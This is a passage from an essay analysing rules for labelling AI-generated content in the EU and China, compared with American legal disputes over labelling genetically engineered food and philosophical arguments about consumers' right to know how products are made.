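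The Commission's interpretation makes sense for a law against deception, because code doesn't mislead people the way a fake news photograph can. It fits less well with how programmers work. The maintainers of Linux, for example, read proposed code and act on it. A court could in principle reject the interpretation, but marking code would still help few ordinary users, because most of them never see the code.

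Art gets a lighter rule, not an exemption. If a deepfake is part of an evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional work, the deployer must disclose it in a way that doesn't spoil the work. The European Commission explains that a full label could affect freedom of expression and the freedom of the arts. It wants "evidently" read strictly because such works could still deceive people, and a work that both informs and entertains must carry the standard label.

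The code suggests putting the disclosure in a description, the credits, an exhibition leaflet, an entrance ticket or the packaging. A notice on a ticket or package can reach customers before they pay, but viewers see one in the end credits only after watching the film. That is hard to reconcile with the Act's requirement to inform people by the time they first see the content.

Much AI-generated art doesn't need even this disclosure, because it isn't a deepfake. In the guidelines' examples, a film with a digital replica of a dead actor needs the disclosure, but a film with real actors in front of an AI-generated prairie does not, and neither does a video game with AI-generated forests and castles. Valve's rule for Steam is much broader, because it covers any AI-generated art that players see.

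Songs are harder to classify. The Commission treats AI music that resembles an existing artist's individual style as a creative deepfake, which needs the lighter disclosure. An AI instrumental that imitates no particular artist presumably needs no disclosure. A song with a generated singer might need it, since a realistic voice can count as that of a person who could plausibly exist, but the Commission also exempts generated voices for fictional characters if nobody is deceived about who is speaking. It is therefore unclear how many of the AI songs Deezer receives each day would need a visible label in the EU.

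Public-interest text needs no label if it has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The reviewer must understand the subject and at least check the facts. A spelling check is not enough, and the exemption lapses if AI makes substantive changes after the review. The Commission doesn't directly explain why review removes the need for a label, but it wants the responsible person or organisation to be easy to find, to support accountability and trust. The reasoning seems to be that readers need less warning about a text if somebody has checked it and will answer for its mistakes. The exemption applies even if AI wrote the whole text, so Article 50 doesn't guarantee a label for readers who simply prefer articles written by people.

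The Act also exempts people from the labelling duty when they use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes. The guidelines, which give no reason for this exemption, apply it to someone who makes deepfakes for fun and posts them on social media, but not to someone who regularly earns money from them. The provider of an image generator must mark its output whatever the user's purpose, even if the output is a fake family portrait for a Christmas card.

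AI tools don't have to mark the results of standard editing or other minor changes. The Commission's examples include correcting grammar, removing dust spots from a photograph and adding colour to a black-and-white one. But removing an object or person requires a mark if it changes the picture's meaning. If Photoshop and Meta had followed this distinction in 2024, fewer photographers would have found their pictures labelled "Made with AI".

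Surprisingly, the list of minor changes includes translating a text with AI. A publisher can therefore sell an AI-translated novel with neither a mark nor a label, even though every word the reader sees comes from the translation. Valve, by contrast, requires developers to disclose AI localisation.

### Five products

The table shows how these rules apply to five products, assuming that a business made each one with AI and published it in the EU after both deadlines.

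| Product | Must the AI company mark it? | Must the publisher label it visibly? |
|---|---|---|
| Painting of a dragon | Yes | No |
| Realistic picture of an invented street protest | Yes | Yes |
| Novel | Yes | No |
| News post that nobody has edited | Yes, unless it is very short | Yes |
| App | No, as far as its code is concerned | No |

Under the Commission's guidelines, a picture of a dragon is not a deepfake, even if it looks like a photograph, because dragons don't exist and the picture, in the Commission's view, can't mislead anyone. The guidelines also exempt a picture of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower, although the tower is real. But human illustrators paint dragons for a living, and a customer who wants to buy from them has as much reason to ask whether AI made a picture of a dragon as whether it made a portrait.

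A realistic AI-generated picture of a protest needs a label even if every face in it is imaginary, because such a protest could have happened. If the picture appeared in an obviously fictional film, the lighter rule for art might apply. The law is mainly meant to prevent deception, but it would not require a label if a private individual posted the picture for no gain, even though it could deceive just as many people.

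The Commission lists AI-generated fantasy novels among the texts that don't inform the public about matters of public interest. Under its guidelines, a self-published AI-generated book on climate change needs a label if nobody competent has reviewed it. A gardening guide is less clear, but a chapter on poisonous plants might count as information about public health.

An AI-generated news post needs no label if an editor checks its facts and takes responsibility for it, but the same text needs one if it appears on an automated website. The label therefore indicates the lack of an editor as much as the use of AI.

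The app's source code, button labels and icon-sized graphics need no mark, but a full-screen illustration in the app does. Buyers don't see this marking on the app's store page, because the store has no duty to look for marks or report them.

### Apps that talk to their users

If an app contains a chatbot, a separate part of Article 50 requires the provider to make sure people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The Commission's example of an obvious case is a computer-controlled character in a single-player game, provided that this is clear to every player, including children.

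This rule applies to what a program contains, not who wrote it, so the notice doesn't help people avoid AI-written software.

The Commission's guidelines discuss consumer law mainly in connection with services whose customers are paying to use AI, such as chatbot subscriptions, AI companions and virtual coaches. EU law requires sellers to describe a product's main characteristics before a customer buys it. The Commission thinks that AI may be one of those characteristics for these services, so the seller may have to mention it even if users would find it obvious once they started. The guidelines don't address whether a seller must also disclose that AI wrote a finished novel.

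### Could consumer law require more?

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, an EU law from 2005, forbids businesses to mislead consumers by what they say or leave out. It lists a product's method of manufacture among the characteristics that sellers must not misrepresent. A shop that sells an AI-generated picture as hand-painted probably breaks this rule if the claim is likely to affect whether people buy it. The same could be true of a publisher that invents a human author, with a photograph and life story, for a book that AI wrote.

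A seller's silence about AI use is harder to challenge than a false claim. An omission is misleading if it leaves out important information that the average consumer needs for an informed decision and is likely to change that decision. Supporters of labelling could cite polls in which large majorities ask for disclosure, and players who refuse to recommend games they otherwise enjoyed because the games contain AI art. The argument is strongest when customers expect human work to be a large part of what they get, as with a commissioned portrait.

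A seller could reply that consumers may want this information without needing it. Abel and Johnson's readers offered no clear premium for a human author, and many Americans are indifferent to AI in games. The legal test concerns the average consumer, not the one who cares most, and sellers don't usually have to explain how they made their goods, such as whether a jumper was knitted by machine.

The seller could not defend themselves solely on the ground that Article 50 requires no label, because the Act's labelling duties apply alongside consumer protection law, as Bontcheva and colleagues note. But a judge might hesitate to find a general duty to label novels in a directive from 2005 when lawmakers had recently chosen to require labels only on public-interest text.

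Consumer law therefore probably covers false claims of human authorship already, and perhaps silence in cases like the portrait. It is much less likely to require a label on every AI-written novel or app. The case for requiring such a label may also weaken as AI spreads, because silence misleads fewer people once they expect AI. If most customers assume that a cheap app contains AI-written code, a developer who doesn't mention it hardly deceives them.

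### Who has signed, and what has happened so far

By 18 November 2026, 266 organisations had signed the code, up from about 190 at the end of July, according to the European Commission. Of these, 103 signed the section on marking and 219 signed the section on visible labels, so 56 signed both. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the marking section. The signatories for visible labels include news sites, advertising agencies, the picture library Getty Images and the National Bank of Romania.

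Several companies that matter to artists are missing from the list, including the image generator Midjourney and the music generators Suno and Udio. Staying out is legal because the code is voluntary, and the Act still applies to them. But regulators and anyone hoping to build a filter that recognises these companies' output will know less about how they mark it.

National authorities do most of the enforcement. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the Commission's AI Office has a limited role, mainly overseeing companies that supply both an AI system and the model it runs on. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to the authorities.

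Poland's AI office opened on 28 October and was the first national enforcement body to be fully set up, according to *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The office can inspect companies, order them to correct problems or stop using a system, and fine them. Brinsa notes in *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof* (2026) that the AI Board's September agenda included both enforcement priorities and the new transparency duties. Brinsa thinks the agenda reads like that of a regulator with cases already under way, but it is weak evidence of that.

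No authority seems to have announced a fine under Article 50 yet, but the grace period for older systems ended only on 2 December (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). The best early evidence on compliance is the upload test that Rijsbosch and colleagues ran in September, when many providers still had time left to comply. Most of the files carried a detectable mark, but few had a SynthID watermark, and the code asks for a watermark as well as metadata. Some of the others may have had watermarks that the researchers couldn't read.

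凤凰网 observes that the law has moved faster than the technical preparation, because the EU is still working on common standards for marks and for detection across companies. For now, the Commission lets providers use their own detection tools, as long as these work with other companies' tools. Under the code, companies can also rely on documented internal tests until recognised benchmarks exist. But a shop that wanted to filter out AI pictures might have to run several companies' detectors on each file, and doing so would give it no legal protection.

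The public may also expect too much of the labels. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Made by AI?* (2026), a news report from the week before the duties began, told readers that any image or text created with AI must have a label. The dragon and the novel are counterexamples, and anyone who believed the report could mistake them for human work.

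## China: a duty to label all AI-generated content

Since 1 September 2025, China's labelling rules have covered text, pictures, sound, video, virtual scenes and "other information" that AI generates, whether or not anyone could mistake it for the real thing. An AI-generated dragon, for example, normally needs a visible label in China but not in the EU. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued the rules with three other government bodies. AGORA, a database of AI laws, has the text in English as *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025).

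Services that generate content must add a visible label and a hidden one. Platforms must check what people upload, and users must declare any AI content they post.

### Corner text, Morse code and metadata

A mandatory national standard sets out what the labels must look like. Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling* has a translation.

| Medium | Label that people can see or hear |
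|---|---|
| Text | Words such as "AI generated", or a superscript "AI", at the start, at the end or partway through |
| Picture | Words at an edge or corner, at least 5% as tall as the picture's shortest side |
| Sound | A spoken notice, or the rhythm short-long-short-short (Morse code for "AI"), at the start, at the end or partway through |
| Video | Words at an edge or corner from the opening frame, of the same relative size, for at least two seconds |
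| Virtual scene | Words at an edge or corner of the opening frame, of the same relative size |

For text and sound, a service can instead show a notice on the screen around the content, for example at the bottom of a chatbot's window.

On a lighthouse picture 1,500 pixels wide and 1,000 high, the text of the visible label must be at least 50 pixels tall. If users can download the picture, the file must include this label. A screenshot keeps the visible label but loses the metadata, though someone can still crop out the corner containing the label. The Measures forbid anyone to maliciously remove, alter or fake labels, or to supply tools for doing so.

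The hidden label is a short record in the file's metadata. For the lighthouse, with invented names and numbers, it might look like this:

```
{"AIGC": {
  "Label": "1",
  "ContentProducer": "LighthouseMaker",
  "ProduceID": "48213",
  "ContentPropagator": "PictureShare",
  "PropagateID": "99071"
}}
```

A "Label" value of 1 means AI made the content, 2 means it may have, and 3 means somebody suspects it did. The other fields list the generator, the platform that distributed the file, and the number each assigned to it. The full format has two more fields that companies can use for security data.

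The government encourages watermarks but doesn't require them. Yu Yonghe, head of the CAC's technology bureau, explained in a February 2026 article that watermarks would be too complex for many small and medium-sized sites (Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China’s AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules* has a translation). Because watermarks are optional, the hidden label is as easy to lose as other metadata.

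### How far "all" goes

The compulsory visible label depends on an older rule, the *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), available in English from AGORA. Article 17 requires the label from services that might confuse or mislead the public. The EU has a similar concern with deception, but China applies the test to the service rather than to each work. The national standard lists picture, music and video generators among the typical services that need labels. A picture of a dragon needs one because the same generator could also produce a fake street protest. Services outside Article 17's list need only offer a labelling function and tell users about it.

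People who post AI content online must declare it, even if they are private individuals sharing it for fun or an editor has checked every fact. The EU exempts both. The Measures set no minimum amount of AI content, so it is unclear whether an illustrator must declare a painting in which AI made only the sky.

The duty still has gaps. The Measures apply to online services, so they don't appear to require a label on a printed novel that a chatbot wrote. The standard defines generation services as only those offered to the public, so a studio that runs its own image generator internally would seem to have no duty to mark the pictures it makes, though it would have to declare any that it posted.

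Neither the Measures nor the standard mentions program code. "Other information" is broad enough to include it, and a chatbot's reply may carry a notice even if the reply contains code. But the standard doesn't explain where a label would go in a program, and a programmer who copies a function out of the chat window leaves the notice behind.

App stores must ask developers whether their apps provide generative AI and, if so, check the developers' material about labelling. As in the EU, this rule applies to apps that contain AI, not to apps that AI wrote.

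### Copies without a visible label

Article 9 lets a service give users a copy without the visible label if they ask for one. An illustrator making a poster, for example, probably doesn't want large letters in the corner of the picture. The service must first make clear in its user agreement that the user is responsible for labelling the content, and it must keep records for at least six months. In the Chinese text, these records include information about who received the copy, but the English translation omits this.

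Article 9 doesn't remove the hidden label, so the platform can still find the metadata if the illustrator uploads the poster without declaring that it is AI-generated. But a screenshot of the poster has neither the visible label nor the metadata. The service's records may then be the only evidence of where the picture came from, and the Measures let the service delete those records after six months.

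### What a platform must do with an upload

Suppose somebody uploads the lighthouse picture to a social network. Article 6 tells the platform what to do:

1. It checks the metadata for a hidden label. If the label identifies the picture as AI-generated, the platform adds a notice telling viewers so.
2. If it finds no hidden label but the user declares AI use, the notice tells viewers that the picture *may be* AI-generated.
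3. If there is no hidden label or declaration, but the platform detects a visible label or other traces of AI, the notice tells viewers that it *suspects* the picture is AI-generated.

In all three cases the platform also adds its own name and a content number to the metadata. The file keeps only the latest platform's record, so the names of earlier platforms disappear.

A platform usually can't verify a user's declaration, so it seems reasonable that the notice says only "may be", even though the user is often the only person who knows whether the content is AI-generated. The three notices at least let viewers distinguish a generator's record from a guess.

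If a picture has lost its metadata and the user doesn't declare that it's AI-generated, the platform has to detect this itself. Yu writes that the system doesn't oblige platforms to detect AI content, because many lack the ability. Some platforms do so anyway. TMTPost's *RedNote to Restrict Distribution of Unmarked AI-Generated Content* (2026) reports that RedNote, a large social network also called Xiaohongshu, would use its own detection to tag AI content that creators hadn't declared, and would show it to fewer people.

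### Many removals, but no compliance rate

According to Yu, the main generation services labelled more than 150 billion items in the first four months, and the main platforms put notices on more than 220 million. A compliance rate can't be calculated from these figures, because nobody has published how many items should have had a label.

The CAC announced its first big enforcement campaign in February 2026. Li (2026), in *China cracks down on unlabeled AI content on Weibo, Douyin*, reports that it had platforms remove more than 13,000 accounts and 543,000 items over missing labels. In April it turned to companies that supply the tools. Jiang (2026), in *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps*, names the video editor Jianying (CapCut abroad), the AI character and story app Catbox, and the generator Jimeng. The penalties included warnings and orders to fix the problems,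 and the CAC punished the individuals responsible, according to *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026), by the state news agency Xinhua.

In March the regulator acknowledged that AI-generated and staged videos were going unlabelled, and blamed inconsistent standards across platforms (Yang's *China's internet regulator announces new video standards*, 2026). In May it ordered platforms to make everyone choose a label before uploading a short video (Xinhua's *China mandates content labeling for short videos*, 2026). The six choices are fiction, AI-generated content, marketing, reposted material, personal opinion and "no label needed".

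An AI-generated advertisement with an invented story fits three of these labels. An uploader can truthfully pick "marketing" without mentioning AI, although the Measures still require them to declare it. When the state broadcaster CCTV tested 12 platforms in June, ten made it choose a label, while JD and Baidu's Baijiahao let it publish without one. The test did not measure whether uploaders choose labels honestly.

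Later figures are even less informative about AI labels. In July 2026 the CAC reported that in about two months platforms had removed 241,000 short videos and corrected or added labels 1.275 million times. These totals cover all six categories, and the offenders it named had staged scenes such as a single father delivering meals with his child. In September the CAC reported removing 5.61 million items, but Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) describes a wider campaign that also covered impersonation and content harmful to children.

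There is no independent test like Indicator's for Chinese platforms. Without one, more removals could mean either that compliance is getting worse or that the regulator is looking harder.

### The user who sued over a wrong label

Platforms under pressure to find unlabelled AI content can also accuse people who didn't use AI. The day before the rules took effect, the law professor Zhang Jiyu recommended making it easier to object when a platform only suspects AI use, and avoiding severe punishment in such cases (环球网's *@内容创作者 明起AI生成内容必须“亮明身份”*).

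A user surnamed Tang was treated much more harshly after posting an answer on a platform that requires creators to label AI content. The platform decided that AI had written the answer, hid it and barred Tang from posting for a day. Tang denied using AI, appealed without success and sued. The platform told the court that software had flagged the text and a person had reviewed it, but it refused to explain how the software worked because that was a technical secret.

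The Beijing Internet Court's summary, *案例丨平台认定用户发布内容为AI生成应当承担解释说明义务* (2026), explains why Tang won. The platform was allowed to check for AI content, but it needed a reasonable basis for its finding. Because it controlled the software and the results, it had to offer evidence or a reasonable explanation. The court ordered the platform to restore Tang's answer and delete the violation from its records, without requiring Tang to prove human authorship.

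The court also thought it unrealistic to demand drafts of an answer written on the spot. Working files can help a wrongly flagged musician or novelist, but someone who types a paragraph straight into a website has none. An appeals process that depends on drafts will fail many honest people who write short texts.

Nobody has published how often this happens. The same court received 6,909 disputes over platforms' penalties in the first ten months of 2026, up from 311 in all of 2024 (费, 2026, *平台删除未标识AI生成文章称“技术秘密无需向作者解释”*). Those disputes also involve online shopping and livestreams, so the rise can't be attributed to AI labels.

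Under the three-step procedure, a platform that only detected traces of AI should have added a "suspected" notice instead of hiding the answer. Platforms have a reason to be strict, since the CAC may punish them for missing AI content. Tang's case makes wrong accusations somewhat riskier for them, but most people won't sue over one hidden answer.

### Tracing content and avoiding it

The CAC wants labels to alert the public and to help the authorities trace content. Xinhua's *China's AI content-labelling rules tame risks* (2026) describes a case where a label might have prevented a misunderstanding. Shortly before the rules began, Wang Hao, who runs a guesthouse in Lanzhou, posted an AI-generated video of his "new Maybach", and "old friends" phoned to ask for loans.

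A viewer who wants to avoid AI videos needs to know only that AI made them, but an investigator tracing a video also wants the generator's name and the content number. The 2022 provisions also require generation services to verify users' identities, for example through a phone number or identity card. If a service's records link the content number to an account, the authorities may be able to identify the person who made a picture. That could help them catch a fraudster, but it could also expose a satirist, and it doesn't help people avoid AI-generated art.

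There is little evidence of how the labels have affected the public. Yu reports that in an official survey one month after the rules began, 76.4% of respondents had noticed more labels and 60% found them useful for identifying AI content. The body that ran the survey also helps write the technical guidance, and Yu doesn't give the sample size. No published study seems to have measured whether the labels changed what people believed or watched, or what creators earned.

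A commentary on the state-run site 中国网, *AI内容强制标识管理，为技术创新划定红线* (2026), argues that compulsory labels protect the public's right to know and to choose. A notice in the opening seconds lets viewers skip an AI video almost at once, rather than finding out in the credits, but they have to do this for every video. The Measures don't require a filter for AI content, and neither Yu's article nor the short-video rules mention one. RedNote's restrictions apply to AI content that creators failed to declare, so a viewer's feed could still be full of properly labelled AI videos.

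China has nevertheless built much of what a filter would need. Platforms that follow the standard record their findings in the same format, so they could let viewers hide everything marked 1 and choose whether to hide items marked 2 or 3. Finding work made without AI would be harder, because "No label needed" is meant for videos of real life and platforms don't show it to viewers.

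## Genetically engineered food: is there a right to know how a product was made?

Supporters of China's labels say the labels protect the public's right to know. Americans have argued over a similar right since the 1990s, mostly about food made with genetic engineering, which changes an organism's DNA in the laboratory. The dispute resembles the one over AI-made art because many people object to the process even when they can't taste, see or measure any difference in the product. American judges have also had to decide whether customers' wish to know is a good enough reason to make sellers tell them.

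### Blue dots on the milk

In November 1993 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved rBST, a laboratory-made version of a hormone that cows produce. Farmers inject cows with it to get more milk. The FDA found no significant difference between milk from treated and untreated cows, so it didn't require a label. Vermont passed its own labelling law, signed in April 1994. Products from treated cows needed a blue dot or a blue shelf label, and shops had to put up a sign that explained the colour and repeated the FDA's finding.

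Dairy and grocery trade groups sued, relying on the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects people from being made to speak as well as from being silenced. In *International Dairy Foods Ass'n v. Amestoy* (1995), the U.S. District Court for the District of Vermont refused to block the law. It noted that Vermont did not claim health or safety as its reason. The state relied instead on strong consumer interest and the public's "right to know".

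Vermont lost the case because of that choice. In 1996 a federal appeals court ruled, by two judges to one, that "consumer curiosity alone" could not justify forcing companies to make even an accurate factual statement. The majority accepted that Vermonters' interest was genuine and had some sympathy for it, as Kysar (2004) recounts in *Preferences for Processes*, a law review article. But they feared that if interest were enough, there would be no limit to what states could make manufacturers disclose. Steven Rosenbaum, a lawyer for the trade groups, welcomed the result and wrote with Taylor, in *Federal Appeals Court Finds State Food Labeling Law Unconstitutional* (Rosenbaum and Taylor, 1996), that it raised serious doubts about rules that merely satisfy a "right to know".

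The third judge, Pierre Leval, thought "curiosity" was a poor description of what Vermonters felt. Dissenting in *International Dairy Foods Ass'n v. Amestoy*, he cited evidence that they considered the hormone unnatural, bad for cows, possibly harmful to people and a threat to small dairy farms. He also thought the companies really wanted to conceal the hormone's use, since some customers would avoid the milk if they knew. He argued that courts protect advertising mainly so that accurate information reaches buyers, and that the majority had used that protection to keep information from them.

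Kysar replies that Leval was deciding a different case, because Vermont itself had taken no position on whether rBST was safe. That is a fair point about the lawsuit, but it matters less for the moral question, because a shopper who worries about cows has the same reason to want the label whatever the state argues in court.

### Vermont tries again

In 2014 Vermont passed Act 120, a broader law on genetically engineered food. Manufacturers of packaged food had to use the words "produced with genetic engineering", or a version with "partially" or "may be", according to *Grocery Manufacturers Ass'n v. Sorrell*, the 2015 ruling on the law. The state gave more reasons this time. The Vermont Public Interest Research Group, a campaign group, told the appeals court in a supporting brief that the reasons included public health and food safety and were not mere "consumer curiosity".

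The manufacturers sued anyway, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Vermont refused to block the labels. They argued, among other things, that the wording was false because people genetically engineer plants, not foods. The judge agreed about the plants but thought a reasonable shopper would understand the label well enough. The Congressional Research Service's *Constitutional Implications of State GE Food Labeling Laws* explains that the court also dismissed most of the claims that federal food law overrode Act 120, but Congress could still pass a law to override the act.

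Congress soon did so. Vermont's labels became compulsory on 1 July 2016, and later that month President Obama signed a federal law that replaced them. The law requires manufacturers to disclose "bioengineered" food, but lets them choose between text, a symbol and a digital link. A package with a link must also carry a telephone number, according to *Natural Grocers v. Perdue*, a 2022 ruling on how the government carried out the law. Congress knew that a link might not help much, since it ordered a study of whether shoppers would have enough access to the information.

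The compromise gave shoppers the information but allowed manufacturers to put it behind a digital link. Someone comparing ten cereals this way has to scan ten boxes, much as a Spotify listener has to check AI credits one song at a time.

### Could an American state require AI labels?

The answer depends partly on a 1985 Supreme Court case about an Ohio lawyer called Philip Zauderer. He had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio require him to mention the costs. Under what lawyers now call the Zauderer test, a government may require a seller to include a statement if:

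1. it is purely factual and uncontroversial information about what the seller offers;
2. the requirement is reasonably related to the government's interest, which in Zauderer's case was preventing deception;
3. the requirement is not unjustified or unduly burdensome.

A rule that doesn't qualify for this test usually faces a harder one, named after the 1980 case *Central Hudson*. The rule must then directly advance a substantial government interest and go no further than necessary. Adler reports in *Compelled Commercial Speech and the Consumer "Right to Know"* (2016) that appeals courts disagree about when the easier test applies. He thinks every compulsory label should have to serve a substantial interest, and that satisfying consumers' curiosity isn't one.

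Suppose a state required a game's store page to include the line "The pictures in this game are AI-generated". The statement would be factual if the law defined its terms and the developer knew how the pictures were made. The case for requiring labels on whatever a detector flags would be much weaker, because some human artists would be forced to make a false statement about their own work.

It is harder to say whether the line is "uncontroversial". It passes if the word means only that nobody disputes the fact, but a line about AI art may fail if the subject itself must be uncontroversial. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to apply the easier test to California's requirement that some clinics display a notice about state-funded abortions. It objected that the notice wasn't about the clinics' own services and that abortion is a controversial topic. A line about a game's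 own pictures avoids the first objection, but its subject may still be too controversial.

The state would also need a better reason than the one Vermont gave in 1995. Preventing deception would be a strong reason where customers expect a human maker. Protecting illustrators' incomes might be another. Leval counted the survival of small farms among Vermont's substantial interests, although he was in the minority.

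Where a label appears also matters, because courts give commercial speech, such as a store page, less protection than a novel or a film. In his dissent, Leval discusses a 1988 case in which the Supreme Court applied its strictest standard to a disclosure required of professional fundraisers, because the disclosure was "inextricably intertwined" with fully protected appeals for charity. Courts could apply the same standard to a compulsory notice inside a film or across the corner of a painting.

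In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a case about a parody video of Kamala Harris, a federal judge in California blocked most of a state law that required labels on AI-altered election parodies. The label's text had to be at least as large as any other text on the screen, and the judge observed that such a label could fill the entire screen. Political satire gets the strongest legal protection, so the ruling is a poor guide to how a court would treat a one-line label on a store page, but it suggests that a court can reject a labelling requirement because the label is too large.

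These limits don't apply to private companies, because the First Amendment restricts only what governments can require. Valve can demand a disclosure from every developer on Steam without having to justify it in court.

### What happened to opinion in Vermont

Opponents of food labels warned that the labels would frighten people, and Vermont's brief experiment let researchers check. *Mandatory labels can improve attitudes toward genetically engineered food* (Kolodinsky and Lusk, 2018) used 7,871 survey responses to compare attitudes in Vermont with those in the rest of the country, before and after the labels appeared. It scored attitudes from 1 to 5, with higher numbers meaning more opposition or concern.

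| Survey | Vermont | Rest of the US |
|---|---|---|
| March 2014 | 3.74 | 3.19 |
| March 2015 | 3.78 | 3.34 |
| March 2016 | 4.01 | 3.16 |
| *Labels become compulsory, July 2016* | | |
| November 2016 | 3.47 | 3.36 |
| March 2017 | 3.72 | 3.19 |

The method is called difference-in-differences. Vermont's average fell by 0.24 after the labels, while the average elsewhere rose by 0.04. If Vermont would otherwise have followed the rest of the country, the labels reduced opposition by 0.28 points. The comparison depends heavily on that assumption because the two surveys asked different questions. Vermonters said by telephone whether they supported or opposed genetically modified organisms in the food supply, while respondents elsewhere said online how worried they were that such food was a health hazard.

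Kolodinsky and Lusk's headline figure, a 19% fall in opposition, comes from a model that lets Vermont and the rest of the country follow separate trends. Opposition in Vermont had been rising before the labels, so this model assumes it would have kept rising, which increases the estimated effect to 0.59 points. The 19% is 0.59 divided by the predicted level with labels. A fall is usually expressed as a share of the predicted level without them, which gives about 16%. The simpler estimate of 0.28 points gives about 7%.

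The evidence that labels reduced opposition is fairly weak. Most of the rise before the labels comes from a single survey, in March 2016, and by March 2017 opposition in Vermont was almost back to its level of three years earlier. The national average was the same in those two months. The labels were also no longer compulsory by the time of either later survey, though many were still on the packaging. The evidence against a large, lasting scare is better, and it comes from real shops, whereas earlier studies had asked people about imaginary labels.

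AI labels on art may not have the same effect. Lusk guessed that shoppers were reassured by seeing the labels on brands they already trusted, according to Wallheimer's announcement of the study for Purdue University. A first novel or a game by an unknown studio has no such brand behind it. Food labels may also calm fears about safety, because people discover that they have been eating engineered food for years without falling ill. Someone who objects to AI art because it replaces illustrators won't be reassured to learn that they have been looking at it for years, and may become angrier.

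The survey also measured attitudes to a technology in general, not to any one product. People could grow more relaxed about AI and still think less of a story with an AI label, as readers did in most of the experiments on fiction.

### Reasons to think buyers have a right

Kysar gives the fullest defence of consumers' preferences about how products are made. Regulators and judges often treat information about a product itself as useful but dismiss interest in how it was made as idle curiosity. He thinks this distinction is far too crude, and gives three reasons people care about production. They may want to change how companies make things, as when shoppers avoid chocolate made with cocoa from farms that use child slaves. They may want to express a view, whether or not anything changes. Or they may want no part in something they consider wrong.

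All three kinds of reason apply to AI. One player may refuse games with AI art to keep illustrators in work, another to register disapproval, and a third because buying one would feel like joining in. The third kind of reason doesn't depend on results, so telling that player that one sale makes no difference doesn't answer it. Kysar's example is kosher food. People usually keep kosher to live in a certain way, not to reform the food industry or send a message.

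Process preferences can also be racist. Kysar mentions white supremacists who boycotted businesses owned by people they considered race traitors, and union labels that served to exclude workers who weren't white. He would forbid discrimination against producers for who they are, but respect objections to a production decision that the manufacturer chose and can reverse. Using an image generator is normally that kind of decision, but using AI is less clearly one for a disabled writer who can't finish a book without it.

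But respecting a preference doesn't oblige anyone to help satisfy it. Adler agrees that people's ethical and religious preferences about production are real and legitimate, but denies that they justify compulsory labels. Polls can't establish such a duty either. Kysar and Adler both observe that people's preferences depend partly on what labels have led them to notice. A majority in favour of AI labels may therefore partly reflect how much people have heard about AI, and a lack of interest in some hidden process may only show that nobody has told them about it.

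Deception would be a stronger ground. If a buyer wrongly assumes that a person painted a portrait, and the seller knows this but says nothing, the seller profits from the mistake. The argument works only where the assumption is common and reasonable. It can be common, since most streaming users in Deezer's 2026 survey believed that their playlists had no fully AI-generated music. But it becomes less reasonable as the use of AI spreads, which has already happened among new Steam games.

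People disagree about whether someone who doesn't want to fund a practice is harmed by doing so unknowingly. Adler compares a diabetic who unknowingly eats sugar with an ethical vegetarian who unknowingly eats an animal product. The diabetic may fall ill even if she never finds out. He argues that the vegetarian is harmed only if somebody tells her, so her harm comes from the information, and upsetting information isn't normally a ground for regulating speech.

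That seems wrong about what the vegetarian wants. She wants to avoid eating animals, not just to avoid hearing that she has eaten one. If only the hearing mattered, a waiter who lied to her about the soup and was never found out would have done her no harm. Adler himself supports laws against fraud, and says that the government has a substantial interest in making sure that transactions are consensual. By that standard, the vegetarian has a complaint that doesn't depend on her feelings, because she never agreed to buy meat. Somebody who pays for a novel to support a writer, and unknowingly pays a person who typed one prompt, can make the same complaint.

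This shows that "what you don't know can't hurt you" is a bad reason for keeping quiet. It doesn't show that a seller must volunteer everything, because a waiter who lies has done something different from one who wasn't asked.

Fisher (2024), in *Something AI Should Tell You*, makes a philosophical case for labelling synthetic content on social media, based in large part on concerns about truth. Generated pictures can look like photographs of things that never happened, and language models make different mistakes from people, so readers need to know which kind of source to be careful about. Fisher accepts that these concerns in principle justify labelling only plausible content, not a picture of a flying cat, though she suspects that labelling everything may be more practical.

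Her argument about art is closer to what a buyer of novels cares about. Fisher thinks most of us would value Picasso's *Guernica* or Jane Austen's *Emma* differently if we discovered that AI had produced it, because part of appreciating art is appreciating the mind and skill of whoever made it. A label would stop people from admiring imagination or depth of feeling that nobody had.

Fisher herself calls this argument "weak", because appreciating art in the wrong way does less damage than many other harms of speech, and "limited", because most posts aren't art. Both points are fair for a social network, where people scroll past pictures for free, but they are less convincing when people buy the work. A reader who has paid for a novel and spent ten hours on it, partly to spend time with another person's mind, has lost more than someone who briefly admired a picture in a feed.

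She also makes an exception for people who copy a chatbot's words into a post and adopt them as their own. She thinks the words become part of that person's expression, so her free speech argument gives no reason to label them. This exception would matter a great deal for books, because a novelist could say the same about a generated chapter. But adopting a view is easier than adopting a skill. I can sincerely endorse a chatbot's sentence about housing policy, but putting my name to its sonnet doesn't mean I can write one.

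### Stigma, ghostwriters and kosher food

The most common objection to compulsory labels is that they imply a defect. A government can't make labels list every fact about a product, so choosing one suggests that it should worry people. Adler imagines organic vegetables labelled "Produced with Animal Feces". The label could be true, but it would presumably still hurt sales.

Vermont tried to soften the implied warning by putting the FDA's reassurance on its milk signs. A store could do better by asking every maker how their product was made and showing every answer. If each book's page said how the text was written, such as "by a person" or "by AI, edited by a person", AI would no longer be the only process that needed a notice. Readers who dislike AI would still avoid the books written with it, but because of their own opinion rather than a hint from the store.

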